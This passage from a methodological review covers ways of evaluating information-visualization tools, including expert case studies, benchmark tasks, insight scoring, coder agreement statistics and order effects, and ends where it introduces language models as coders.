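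The same year, Shneiderman and Plaisant proposed a more radical change in *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools*. They recommended long-term case studies, in which an evaluator works closely for several weeks or months with three to five experts who are doing their own work. They thought that studies like the 2005 one could teach a lot, but noted that its participants were hard to motivate and their insights were "of modest interest".

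The evaluator first documents the method that the new tool will replace or supplement and agrees with each expert on what would count as professional success. For a scientist, this could be submitting a paper. She then trains the experts until they are proficient, visits them regularly, records which features they use, and gives each a log book for problems and insights. She should encourage them to use other software when it suits the task better, because otherwise they may use the new tool just to please her.

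Shneiderman and Plaisant's main example is a study of HCE, the tool with the lowest insight count in 2005. Five people agreed to use it for up to six weeks and to be observed for about an hour a week. Two dropped out. Shneiderman and Plaisant report that the other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made important scientific discoveries, including a strong association between a gene and body composition.

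The two studies tested HCE under very different conditions, which could explain why their results look contradictory. The case studies concentrated on a feature that ranks charts by how interesting they are likely to be, which the 2005 participants did not have. The experts also had weeks to learn the software and worked on problems they cared about. A low score from beginners is therefore weak evidence about what experts can do with a tool.

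The case studies can't show how much of the success was due to HCE. The researchers gave the experts extra help and changed the software when they asked. Nobody did the same work without HCE, so the experts might have made these discoveries with their old software and a helpful assistant. And if the two people who dropped out did so because the tool was useless to them, the results from the three who stayed overstate how useful it is.

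Shneiderman and Plaisant concede that it is often difficult to attribute success to a piece of software, since new results from colleagues or a change of management can matter just as much. They hope that combining several kinds of evidence will help. If observations, interviews and usage records all show that people use a feature often, researchers can be more confident that it is valuable. This works well for finding out what people use, but people could often use a feature that contributed nothing to their discovery.

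Evaluators could recover some control by comparing each expert's work before and after they start using the tool. Shneiderman and Plaisant also suggest that users need not all start at once, so that the evaluator can improve the training along the way. The experts still waiting to start could then serve as a comparison group, though a very rough one with three to five people in different professions.

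The two authors' laboratory at the University of Maryland has continued to use the method. According to HCIL's *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, evaluators measure success by how well the analysts do in their own work, and some of the studies led to papers that the evaluators wrote with the analysts. A joint paper is good evidence that the work was worth doing, but it also gives the evaluator a personal stake in the success she is measuring.

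### The Atlas study

The evaluation of a recent research tool was again small and short. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser for a knowledge graph of research on how people and AI systems interact. A language model extracted 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers, such as the claim that transparency increases trust. Users can follow links between concepts and open the study behind each claim.

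Ten researchers and students took part in the study. Five used Atlas, after five minutes of exploring it, and five used their usual literature search tools. All thought aloud in sessions scheduled for 45 minutes. They first wrote short summaries of the evidence on two set questions, one about how language models affect critical thinking and one about trust in medical AI. Someone who had not helped develop the interface wrote the questions, to reduce the risk of favoring Atlas. Two experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool each writer had used.

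| Mean rating | Atlas | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| Structure | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| Relevance | 3.25 | 3.05 |
| Overall | 3.03 | 2.87 |

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant. The overall gap of 0.16 points is less than a quarter of the spread of the ratings (standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.75). If people differ about as much as the ratings do, an experiment would need roughly 300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting such a gap. For coverage, where the difference was largest, about 60 per group would be enough. The results are therefore compatible with Atlas helping, making no difference, or doing some harm.

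The comparison may also have been unfair to Atlas, since its users had five minutes of practice while the others used tools they already knew. Those tools presumably varied from person to person, so it is hard to say exactly what Atlas was compared with.

The participants then explored a topic of their choice and proposed a research question. This task is much closer to what an exploratory tool is for, but the researchers did not score the results or compare the two groups on them. In one example they describe, an Atlas user followed a link between the game Minecraft and knowledge about AI, became interested in using games for education, and reported finding papers that they "otherwise would not have searched for". The 2005 scheme would probably count this as an unexpected insight. To compare it with what people found using their usual tools, coders would have had to score the findings in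 all ten recordings in the same way.

The researchers sorted the Atlas users' reflections by the design goals of the interface. This helps with improving the software, for example by showing that one participant found the large graph visually overwhelming, but it reveals less about whether people learned anything true. Another participant found results that seemed to contradict each other and could not tell whether the studies disagreed or the software had made a mistake. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that the reflections do not establish whether participants checked claims against the sources.

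Other evaluators rely on participants' own ratings. *Atlas* (2026), about an unrelated tool with the same name, reports a study of software for examining what AI agents produced during a long run. Thirteen of the 14 participants said they could make better sense of the results with the new tool than with a simpler interface, and all 14 preferred it for this purpose. But some participants found the two interfaces about equally useful for some questions, such as whether the findings contradicted one another.

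## Tasks with fixed answers, and when they disagree with insight scores

An evaluator who sets the questions avoids many of the difficulties in these studies, such as deciding where one insight ends and the next begins, or finding a biologist to judge how important each one is. *BELIV '10* (2010), the proceedings of a workshop on new ways of evaluating visualizations, describes standard metrics like time and errors as still "the workhorse of evaluation", although a growing number of people in the field wanted something better suited to visualization.

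### The case for benchmark tasks

With an answer key, the score hardly depends on who grades the answers. In *An Insight- and Task-based Methodology for Evaluating Spatiotemporal Visual Analytics*, Gomez, Guo and colleagues (2014) asked questions such as where a woman named Angela Barnett had posted a message on May 5 about stylish watches. The data contain one right answer, so two graders would almost always agree, and neither would need any expertise.

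Another laboratory can also repeat the test. Fekete and Plaisant (2004), in *Les leçons tirées des deux compétitions de visualisation d'information*, describe a benchmark as a data set with a list of tasks, mostly about finding facts in it, and argue that information visualization needs benchmarks to make progress. Grinstein, Hoffman and colleagues (1999) made a similar case for data-mining tools in *Benchmark Development for the Evaluation of Visualization for Data Mining*. Laboratories that use the same data and tasks can compare a new tool, at least roughly, with tools others tested years earlier. *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization* offers a standard list of tasks for network diagrams, partly so that evaluators can generalize from a series of experiments.

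Benchmark tasks also make it easier to detect a difference between tools. If a participant's time varies from question to question with a standard deviation of *s*, her average time over *k* independent questions has a standard deviation of *s*/√*k*. Asking 16 questions instead of one therefore cuts this random error to a quarter. An open-ended session gives only one total per person. Tasks also make it easier to run a within-subjects design, where each participant uses every tool, because the evaluator can write a new question of the same kind for each tool.

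Tasks can also show which parts of a design help with which questions. Biologists draw the interactions between molecules in a cell as a network of nodes and links, called a pathway diagram, and often want to see how active each gene is at several times. A designer can color the nodes to show activity at one time point and add a slider for moving to the others. Saraiya, Lee and North (2005), in *Visualization of Graphs with Associated Timeseries Data*, found that this design may make people more accurate on questions about a single time point or how nodes differ between two time points.

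A designer can put a small chart inside every node of a diagram, or draw a miniature copy of the whole diagram for each time point. The dissertation *Insight-Based Studies for Pathway and Microarray Visualization Tools* found that people did better with charts inside the nodes when they answered questions about a single node or looked for unusual nodes, and better with the miniature copies when they answered questions about overall changes or looked for interesting time points. A designer can act on results like these, but if she knew only that one display had produced more insights than the other, she would have to guess why.

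### The case against them

When an evaluator compares whole programs, it is harder to tell how their design affected the results. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2011) describe a study in which 83 students answered set questions with three commercial tools, and their success depended on several factors mixed together. Slides from the University of Washington (2022) describe a comparison between an ordinary file explorer and the hyperbolic tree, a display that enlarges the part of a hierarchy the user is looking at. Researchers at Xerox PARC gave people retrieval and comparison tasks of varying complexity and found no significant differences in performance. They also tracked people's eyes, and according to the slides, people navigated by reading the labels. If so, the tasks may have tested the labels as much as the layout.

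A more basic objection is that an evaluator has to simplify a task to score it. Stasko, in *Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations*, accepts that benchmark tasks can help determine whether a display is usable but thinks they miss the main benefits of visualization, such as prompting people to ask insightful questions. An evaluator can't use an answer key to give credit for this, because the participant contributes a question rather than an answer.

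The evaluator must also know in advance what is worth finding. She usually writes her questions after looking through the data, so they cover what she noticed with the tools she had. If she built one of the tools under test, she may unintentionally ask about what it shows well. The dissertation on pathway tools notes that designing tasks is especially difficult for large and complicated data sets, and those are the ones people most need help exploring.

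Even when each question is fair, the mix of questions can decide which display wins. Suppose an evaluator tests the pathway displays with ten questions about single nodes and two about overall changes. The display with charts inside the nodes will probably win. If she reverses the proportions, the display with miniature copies probably will. She could avoid this by reporting the results for each kind of question separately, but someone who has to choose one display would still need to know how often biologists ask each kind, and people who explore data without a definite question can't provide that information.

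A person exploring data has to decide which step to do next, even if she can do every step quickly. Benchmark tasks don't test this, because the step is already chosen. This weakens one possible defense of tasks, that exploration consists of simple steps, so a display that speeds up each step should speed up the whole. *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization* breaks tasks down in this way, treating every complex task as a series of simple ones performed on parts of a graph.

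### Writing questions that resemble insights

Critics of simple tasks can still use tasks with fixed answers. In 2006, Chris North proposed that researchers drop simple tasks from their experiments and use both complex benchmark tasks and open-ended sessions, according to *Inferential Tasks as an Evaluation Technique for Visualization* (Suh, Mosca and colleagues, 2022).

An evaluator can run a few open-ended sessions first to find out what the complex tasks should cover. She could, for example, write questions to match the categories from the 2005 pilot study. For an overview, she could ask when the largest number of genes are active. For a pattern, she could ask which genes rise and then fall, and for a group, which genes behave alike. She can work out the answer to each question beforehand, and together the questions cover the kinds of things people report unprompted. They don't cover the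 rare finding that no one made in the pilot study, which may be the most valuable one.

Suh and colleagues leave part of the question to the participant. In their "inferential task," a participant draws a specified chart and decides what is notable about it. She then searches the rest of the data for another chart with the same characteristic and compares the two. In their example, she plots a shop's monthly sweatshirt sales for 2016 and looks for another item with a similar sales pattern. She might notice that sales peak at the end of the year, that October differs from the rest of the fall, or that sales go down and then up.

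They tried this online with data about movies and two programs for making charts. Voyager 2 recommends charts, while Polestar does not. In the first task, participants plotted each movie's number of IMDb votes against its IMDb rating and looked for another variable with a similar relationship to the rating. There were up to six charts to consider, and two were correct. In the second task, they plotted American box-office takings against worldwide takings and looked for another pair of variables that were related in the same way. There were up to 30 combinations to consider, and one was correct.

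Voyager 2 users were more accurate on the first task and faster on both, so the method can reveal a difference between two exploratory tools without anyone coding videotape. But accuracy was low overall, particularly on the second task, and Suh and colleagues could not tell whether participants who failed had misjudged the first chart or gone wrong during the search. Correct answers are also ambiguous. Someone who picked one of the six charts at random in the first task would be right one time in three, and a program that displays recommended charts may show users the answer, so they only have to recognize the shape.

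Suh and colleagues suggest asking participants, before they start searching, to write down what they noticed. This would show where people go wrong. It would also stop them from deciding what they had noticed only after finding a chart that matched.

The evaluator still has to know what is worth finding. If she asks participants to look for any interesting relation, she has to list everything they could correctly notice, the problem that first led researchers to open-ended sessions. If she asks for a particular kind of curve, the list is short but the task is close to a simple lookup. Suh and colleagues present inferential tasks as a midpoint that complements both methods, which seems right. These tasks address the complaint that benchmark questions are too simple much better than the complaint that the evaluator chooses them.

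### Two experiments on the same displays

Evaluating the same displays with both methods is the direct way to find out whether the choice of method matters. *Comparing benchmark task and insight evaluation methods on timeseries graph visualizations*, presented at the 2010 workshop, did this for graphs with time-series data. Its criteria included the conclusions that each method led to. North, Saraiya and Duca, who also conducted the 2005 insight study, followed it with a journal article, *A comparison of benchmark task and insight evaluation methods for information visualization* (2011).

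Gomez and colleagues had one group of participants do benchmark tasks and a separate group take part in an insight experiment. The tasks were complex enough to fit into the same categories as the insights, so the researchers could directly compare what each display helped people do with what it prompted them to do. The insight results partly supported and partly contradicted the benchmark results.

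We should expect some disagreement between two experiments even if both methods measure the same thing, because the participants were different people and one group may have been more skilled or more talkative. But we should also expect conflict with perfectly matched groups, because someone who can find an unusual node when asked to may never look for one on her own. A display could therefore do well on a task about unusual nodes while its users report few insights about them. The reverse could happen if a display makes one striking pattern obvious but is awkward for answering specific questions.

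If this explanation is correct, neither method is wrong when the two conflict. Tasks measure what people can find with a display once they know what to look for, while results from open-ended sessions also depend on whether people think to look for it. An evaluator who runs only one type of experiment will not know whether the other would have ranked the displays differently.

She might also want to study how participants work. *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* (2020) describes a comparison of three methods: benchmark tasks, insights, and the strategies people use to solve problems. The insights showed which kinds of finding a tool encouraged or hindered, but the strategies were more useful for working out how to improve it.

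### Alternating tasks with exploration

Gomez and colleagues wanted to measure both task performance and insight in the same people in one session. If they ran a full task study and then a full insight study, participants might report a few shallow insights after the long series of tasks so that they could go home. If the exploration came first, participants might be too tired to do well on the tasks.

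The researchers therefore alternated short blocks of tasks with periods of exploration, a method they call layered insight- and task-based evaluation, or LITE. They expected the tasks to give participants practice with the display and a sense of making progress. They also chose simple tasks that were unlikely to produce insights on their own, because otherwise they would be measuring discoveries that they had handed to the participants. (One of their sample questions does concern a message about loss of appetite, which an alert participant could take as a clue to the epidemic she was about to investigate.)

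The data were short messages, similar to tweets, from residents of an imaginary city during an epidemic. The small data set had 139 messages by 10 people, and the large one had 999 messages by 74 people. Both covered 22 days and 13 neighborhoods. Each message and each person was a node, and a link joined each message to its author.

Four layouts arranged these nodes in different ways:

- The force-directed layout spreads the nodes out by simulating physical forces between them, so a node's position says nothing about when or where someone posted the message. It served as the control condition.
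- The space layout puts each message on a map of the city.
- The time layout places the messages along a timeline.
- The time-and-space layout has a timeline running across the screen and a row for each neighborhood.

With all four, participants could use a slider and a set of checkboxes to hide messages from outside chosen dates or neighborhoods.

The 24 participants were mostly students. Twelve worked with the small data set and twelve with the large one, and everyone used all four layouts, in varying order. After about 20 minutes of training, participants did four tasks with their first layout. In each task, they were given three of four facts about a message (its author, content, date and place) and had to find the fourth. They then explored the data for at least three minutes and typed whatever they noticed about the epidemic, such as whether there was an outbreak, where it started and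 how it spread. They repeated this with the other three layouts, for 16 tasks and four periods of exploration in all, which took 40 to 60 minutes on average.

### How they scored an observation

Instead of asking an expert to judge domain value, Gomez and colleagues used a rule that anyone familiar with the data can apply:

score = *b* + *n*

Here *b* is 2 if the observation makes a claim that the participant has not made before and 0 if it doesn't. A claim can be a hypothesis, a question or a general remark. The number of new data points that she cites in support is *n*. The participant's total for a layout is the sum of the scores of all her observations from one period of exploration.

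Suppose a participant writes that the outbreak seems to have started Downtown, and cites a message that John Doe posted from there on April 19 about feeling sick. She gets 2 points for the claim and 1 for the message, for a total of 3. Citing a second sick resident would raise the total to 4. If she repeats the claim with her next layout and cites one new message, she gets only 1 point. Everyone explores the same data four times, and the researchers did not want to count a discovery twice.

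The rule gives credit for evidence, which a plain count of insights does not. It also makes coding faster and cheaper, though it did not remove all disagreement between the two coders. But the score does not depend on whether the claim is true. If the outbreak had started somewhere else, the observation about Downtown would still score 3. Some participants began their list with "Yes" in answer to the researchers' questions, and the researchers interpreted this as a belief that there was an outbreak. Such an answer would presumably earn 2 points under the rule, even though the participant might have guessed it from the wording of the instructions.

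The scores are also small. The average total for a layout ranged from 3.3 to 6.0 points, about what someone would get for one or two claims with a little evidence. A gap of two points between layouts could come from one extra claim per person.

### What changed with the layout

The table shows the average times and ratings for each layout. The times are averages of the mean times that Gomez and colleagues report for the four kinds of task, excluding wrong answers. The ratings are participants' answers, from 1 to 7, when asked whether the layout helped them understand what was happening in the data.

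| Layout | Seconds per task, small / large data | Insight score, small / large | Rated understanding, small / large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force-directed | 49 / 52 | 4.6 / 4.7 | 3.3 / 1.6 |
| Space | 52 / 72 | 4.3 / 5.7 | 5.7 / 5.0 |
| Time | 46 / 57 | 3.4 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 4.5 |
| Time and space | 53 / 61 | 6.0 / 3.3 | 5.4 / 5.3 |

Participants answered 96% of the tasks correctly, and accuracy did not differ significantly between layouts. The tasks were so easy that only about 15 of 384 answers were wrong, too few to tell the four layouts apart, so only the times could have revealed a difference.

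Gomez and colleagues predicted that people would be fastest with the time-and-space layout and slowest with the force-directed one. Their results did not support this prediction, but did not establish the opposite either. When times were averaged over both data sets and all the tasks, they did not differ significantly between layouts (p = 0.147 for the main effect of layout). In their abstract, they report that participants were on average faster with the force-directed layout "with one dataset", which was the large one, according to the table. With the small data set, people were fastest with the time layout. The claim in the abstract describes averages in one group of 12 people, and someone who reads only the abstract could easily take it for a firmer result than it is.

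The filters probably explain why the layouts made so little difference. When a task gave both the date and the neighborhood, participants could hide all but a few messages and look through those, wherever they were on the screen. Participants were faster on the two kinds of task that gave both facts. They may also have lost time with the other layouts by checking their answers against the timeline or the map. So the tasks mostly measured how well people used the filters, which were the same in all conditions.

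Layout had no significant main effect on the insight scores either, but its effect depended on the size of the data set (an interaction, p = 0.035). The time-and-space layout had the highest average score of the four with the small data set and the lowest with the large one. Averaged over both, it scored 4.65, the same as the force-directed layout. An evaluator who looked only at the overall averages would conclude that the two layouts were equally good, though each may be better for data of a certain size.

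The evidence for this reversal is only suggestive, despite a p-value of 0.035, because the researchers had not predicted the interaction and ran many other tests. To show that it is real, they would have to repeat the study with new participants, and ideally with several sizes of data set. One possible explanation is that a grid of days and neighborhoods is easy to read with 139 messages but becomes too crowded with 999.

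The ratings differed much more clearly. Layout had a strong effect on how well people thought they had understood the data (p < 0.001), and they rated the force-directed layout significantly lower than each of the others. The time-and-space layout was rated highest, but not significantly higher than the other two. Judging by the published statistics, this analysis included only 19 of the 24 participants, probably because some had left an answer blank, but that is unlikely to matter with a gap this large. Participants rated the layouts after seeing all four, so they may have rated the force-directed one lower because the other three showed a map, a timeline or both.

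The measures differ most for the large data set. People were fastest on average with the force-directed layout on three of the four kinds of task, though on one of these the lead was only about a tenth of a second. None preferred it for any kind of task. They said the time-and-space layout had helped them understand the data best, but their insight scores with it were the lowest of all. The insight score doesn't measure how much they learned, since it gives credit for false claims and none for anything they understood but did not type in. The low scores therefore don't show that they were mistaken about how much they had learned.

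Gomez and colleagues suggest the force-directed layout if fast searching matters most, and the space or time-and-space layout if users' preferences matter most. The suggestion about preferences has good support. The suggestion about speed depends on differences in time that could easily be due to chance, and a larger study with harder tasks might well reverse it. They acknowledge that a combined session has room for fewer tasks than a dedicated experiment, and that two separate studies would take longer but might give more powerful results.

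## How repeatable insight scores are

In the layered study by Gomez and colleagues, the largest gap between two layouts on the same data was about 2.5 points on the insight score. Another team repeating the study might well find a different gap, because its coders could judge the same remarks differently, its participants could be more talkative, and changes to the instructions or the order of the layouts could affect what people wrote.

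Evaluators have paid little attention to the people who score insights. Gomez and colleagues noted in 2014 that some earlier studies did not make clear whether more than one person had scored the insights, or how well the scorers agreed. They published agreement figures for their own study.

### Two coders and 96 scores

Two of the authors, both doctoral students, independently scored all 96 sets of observations, one for each participant and layout. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. The two scores were within 2 points of each other on 81 sets (84%) and matched exactly on 36 (37.5%).

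A tolerance of 2 points is generous. The scoring rule gives 2 points for a whole new claim, so two coders who disagreed about whether a participant had said anything new could still fall within it. The tolerance is also about three-quarters of the widest gap between layouts, whose average scores ranged from about 3.3 to 6.0. If the coders had assigned these same scores at random, they would still have come within 2 points of each other about 40% of the time.

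The disagreement between the two coders affects the results less than this suggests, because the study compares averages. Given the spread of the scores, a correlation of 0.87 implies that the difference between the coders' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Gomez and colleagues used the average of the two coders, which leaves an error of about 0.85 points in each score. Averaging over the twelve people in each group reduces that error to 0.85/√12, or about 0.25 points. The standard errors of the layout averages, which also reflect differences between participants, were between 0.6 and 1.3 points, and error-free coding would have made them only about 4% smaller.

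A constant bias doesn't affect the comparison either. If one coder gives everyone an extra point, the averages for all four layouts go up by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

All this assumes that the coders' errors don't depend on the layout. Someone looking at a timeline will probably mention more dates. If one coder counts each date as a new piece of evidence and the other doesn't, they will disagree mostly about the layouts with timelines, and this error won't average out however many people take part. If both coders count the dates, they will agree, but the scores will still be biased toward timelines.

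### Perfect correlation without agreement

In this invented example, three coders score four sessions, two with tool P and two with tool Q.

| Session | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tool P) | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 (tool P) | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 (tool Q) | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 (tool Q) | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Average lead of Q over P | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Every pair of coders has a correlation of 1, but no two coders give a session the same score. Coder B's score is always 2 points higher than coder A's, which doesn't affect the comparison between the tools. Coder C's score is always twice coder A's, so Q's lead doubles as well.

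An intraclass correlation is better suited to numerical scores like these. It estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between sessions rather than from the coders. The consistency version ignores a constant bias between coders, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. For coders A and B, the correlation is 1 for consistency but 0.68 for absolute agreement. For coders A and C, the values are 0.80 and 0.34.

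Consistency is enough if every coder scores every session and the evaluator only wants to compare tools. If the coders divide the sessions among themselves, she needs absolute agreement, because a strict coder might get most of the sessions with one tool and lower that tool's scores.

For categories, such as whether an insight led to a hypothesis, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

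Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two coders each find a hypothesis in 10% of the insights and agree on 88% of them. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance, so kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. *Characterizing Visualization Insights through Entity-Based Interaction* (He, Vuong and Jacucci, 2022) uses a common scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels are only conventions, and a kappa that is high enough for a rough description may be too low for detecting a small difference between tools.

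Plain percentage agreement is easy to understand and worth reporting next to either statistic, but it is misleading on its own when one category is rare, as hypotheses are in most insight studies.

Two coders' scores for individual insights can be compared only if both coders work from the same list of insights. If one coder splits a remark into three insights and the other keeps it whole, their scores for that remark can't be paired. Gomez and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing totals, but totals don't distinguish errors in splitting remarks from errors in judging an insight's value. An evaluator could separate the two by having both coders mark the insights independently, reporting how much their lists overlap, and then having both score a common list.

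### Judging the value of an insight

*Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* gives agreement figures for individual insights. Fourteen cancer researchers explored data on how drugs affect tumors with particular mutations, and typed notes as they went. The notes were already separate, and removing requests for data and comments on the interface left 59 insights. Two experts who co-wrote the paper agreed on detailed written criteria, then independently graded each insight from 1 to 5.

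The graders agreed only weakly. The paper reports Kendall's tau-b, which measures how often two graders put a pair of insights in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Quality | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|
| Breadth or depth | 0.423 |
| Directed or unexpected | 0.415 |
| Correctness | 0.290 |
| Domain value | 0.245 |

Without ties, a value of 0.245 would mean that the two experts ranked about 62% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experts agreed least on domain value, which is a problem for insight scores.

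The criteria may partly explain the disagreement. An insight that revealed a pattern could get any grade from 3 to 5, so one expert could give it a 3 and the other a 5 while both followed the criteria. The experts later discussed every insight whose grades differed by more than one point, and either changed or kept their grades. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but the final grades no longer show how well two people would agree if they graded independently.

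The results of this study and the layered study don't really conflict. The layered study's rule mostly involves counting, and Gomez and colleagues added up several observations before comparing coders. Their scores are more repeatable, but they are a weaker measure of whether an insight matters.

### Differences between participants

Participants vary much more than coders do. In the scores behind the layered study's charts, one participant averaged 8.4 points per layout and two others averaged 1.25. Each person used all four layouts, so this difference mostly cancels out when comparing layouts, but it would not in a between-subjects study like the one from 2005.

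A within-subjects design only partly solves the problem. One participant with the large data set scored 15 with the time layout and 1 with the time-and-space layout. Without this participant, the gap between the two layouts' averages falls from 2.1 points to 1.0. Having more participants would reduce one person's effect on the averages, which more careful coding would not do.

Some of the variation is related to personality. Alves, Dias and colleagues, in *How Personality and Visual Channels Affect Insight Generation*, gave 51 people a personality questionnaire and asked what they had noticed in three charts of hierarchical data. Those who were more open to experience tended to report more insights. According to their summary of earlier work by Green and Fisher, people also reported more insights if they were introverted, emotionally stable, or tended to believe that outside forces control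 their lives. The result for introverts would be surprising if insight counts mostly reflected how talkative people are.

Alves and colleagues suggest controlling for personality. In a large study, random assignment balances personality across groups on average. In a small one, it may be more practical to give everyone a short practice session with the same neutral chart, count their insights, and use the count to adjust for how much each person tends to report. An evaluator would have to plan this adjustment in advance so that she couldn't choose the one that favored her tool.

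Motivation matters too. He and colleagues paid online workers $1.60 each to explore a chart of countries' carbon dioxide emissions and publish notes about it. They discarded 18 people's work as low quality, including notes such as "India VS China". The remaining 158 people spent anywhere from under 4 minutes to more than an hour and a half on the task.

### What the instructions ask for

He and colleagues asked each participant for at least five notes and got 828 from 158 people, an average of 5.2. Most people evidently stopped at or near the minimum, so the total mainly reflects the instructions. This didn't matter for their study, which examined the types of insight people reported, but it would invalidate a comparison of two tools by number of insights.

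The cancer researchers also had to write at least five notes, and they averaged about six. In the pilot study, two participants were told to write as many as possible, with extra pay for reaching a certain number of useful ones. They wrote about 20 notes each, though 13 of the 40 were later rejected as simple observations or unconnected to the data. Two people are too few to estimate the effect of the instructions, but only an exceptionally good tool would triple the number of insights.

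Gomez and colleagues also had trouble with their prompts. Pilot participants practically skipped the exploration, so the researchers hid the "Next" button for the first three minutes. In the main study, a few people seemed to number their answers to match the three questions in the prompt, which limited them to three observations. One participant forgot that every layout showed the same data, and wrote about her fourth that the outbreak "Seems more over the place this time". Her remark might count as a new claim, though it came from a misunderstanding.

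Thinking aloud could also change what people find. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) compared people who talked while solving problems with people who worked silently. The silent group found the correct solution in 53% of trials and the talking group in 49%, and the talkers took significantly longer to respond. The difference in accuracy is small, and it comes from problems with correct solutions rather than open-ended exploration. If everyone in an insight study thinks aloud, the slowdown shouldn't favor either tool unless one of them takes so much attention that its users find it harder to talk.

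### The first layout people see

In the layered study, the order in which people saw the layouts had a strong effect on both their insight scores and the time they spent exploring (p < 0.001 for each), while the layout had no significant main effect on either. People spent longer on the first layout they saw than on any of the other three, and they scored higher with it than with the third or fourth.

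Some decline was inevitable, because everyone explored the same data four times and got no credit for repeating a claim. People may also have grown tired or bored. The study can't separate these explanations, but using new data for each layout would help.

Gomez and colleagues dealt with the order effect by counterbalancing, or varying the order so that no layout has an advantage from its position. They used a balanced Latin square. With four layouts, A to D, one such square has the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each layout appears once in each position and comes immediately after every other layout exactly once. If people score 3 points higher with whichever layout they see first, every layout gets this bonus equally often, so the differences between the layouts' average scores don't change.

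Even with counterbalancing, a layout's scores still vary with viewing order, because some people saw it first, when they had plenty to discover, and others saw it last. This variation makes a real difference between layouts harder to detect unless layout and position are included in the same statistical analysis. Gomez and colleagues tested the two separately.

Showing each layout equally often in every position also can't correct for what people learn from one layout and carry over to the next. Suppose the time layout makes it obvious when the outbreak began. People who see it first get credit for this discovery and can't get credit for it again with the other three layouts. This lowers the other layouts' scores, so the time layout's lead is larger than it would be if each layout had new participants. The bias could also go the other way, if people learn from the time layout which dates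 matter and then find more evidence with the next layout.

An evaluator can check for this by looking only at the first layout each person used, since nothing came before it. In the layered study, this leaves three people per layout for each data set, too few to show much. A study with enough participants to make this check useful might as well give each person only one layout.

### Coding manuals and blind double coding

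A coding manual gives rules and examples for splitting and scoring remarks. He and colleagues wrote theirs after one of them had read most of the notes. Two of them then independently coded 50 randomly chosen notes and agreed on over 90% of them for every characteristic except whether a note described an overview or a detail. They added a rule that a trend with a specific range of years counts as a mixture of the two, coded 30 other notes, and passed 90% agreement on this characteristic as well. One person then coded the rest.

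This procedure takes little effort and is clearly better than having one person code everything without a test. But He and colleagues did not adjust the 90% agreement for chance, and most of the notes were factually correct, so two coders would often agree about correctness even if they hardly checked. The test also can't show whether the remaining coder's standards drifted over the hundreds of notes that followed. She could check by mixing in some notes she had already coded and comparing her old and new codes.

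Coders can still disagree after practice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), two research assistants coded educational dialogues after extensive discussion of difficult cases, such as how to tell a confused student from a frustrated one who just wants the answer. Their kappas ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 and were lowest for the category that seemed to require the most subjective judgment.

In blind double coding, two people score everything without seeing each other's scores or knowing which tool a participant used. Comparing their scores helps reveal random errors, and hiding the tool helps keep a coder's hopes for it from biasing the scores. Hiding the tool matters more when the coders designed or built the tools. Participants can reveal the tool by mentioning "the map" or "the timeline", so someone else would have to replace such words in the transcripts before the coders read them.

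Participants can also record their own insights, which leaves coders less splitting to do but, as with the students' reports on anorexia data, doesn't eliminate the problem. Gomez and colleagues asked for a numbered list, but people's styles differed so much that individual insights were hard to count. They suggest building the record into the interface, as Jianu and Laidlaw did with a tool in which users construct a hypothesis about how proteins interact by clicking on them. Every hypothesis then has the same form, but a finding that doesn't fit this form may go unrecorded.

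### Inferring insights from interaction logs

Software can record every click without interrupting anyone, so if certain actions reliably led to good insights, an evaluator could count those actions instead of coding remarks. Guo and colleagues (2016), as summarized by He and colleagues, found that people who explored more reported more insights, while filtering seemed to make it harder to discover facts. But motivated people probably click more and write more, so the correlation doesn't show that the clicks produced the insights.

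*Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* looked for links between log patterns and the experts' grades. People who opened the details of items they had selected tended to have insights with higher domain value (tau-b = 0.365, p = 0.081). The lowest reported p-value was 0.024, for a link between a similar pattern and unexpected insights. The researchers set the significance threshold at 0.003 because they tested many pairs, so none of the reported relations was significant. With only fourteen participants and such noisy grades, the study could easily have missed a real relation, but its results don't justify using clicks as a substitute for grades.

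In the much larger 2022 study, He and colleagues tried to predict the type of each note with two machine-learning methods. They trained the methods on 80% of the notes and tested them on the rest, keeping all of a person's notes on the same side of the split.

| What the programs predicted | Kappa from actions | Kappa from cited chart elements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, comparison or grouping | 0.15–0.22 | 0.56–0.60 |
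| Overview, detail or a mixture | 0.12–0.16 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Use of prior knowledge | 0.15–0.31 | 0.23–0.31 |

The actions were poor predictors. One likely reason is that the logs included everything a person had done since starting the task, most of which had nothing to do with the note in question.

The chart elements that people cited in their notes predicted the type of insight better than the logs did, but partly because of how the coders defined the types. A "statement" describes a single country and a "comparison" describes several, so a program can largely distinguish them by counting the countries cited in a note. People also had to add these citations by hand. Neither citations nor logs predicted whether an insight was valuable, but logs are still useful for finding out how someone arrived at an insight once a coder has identified it.

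### Language models as coders

A language model can apply a coding manual to thousands of remarks for much less than human coders cost. Several recent studies have tested how well models do this by comparing the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people, which is fairer than expecting the model to match one person perfectly.

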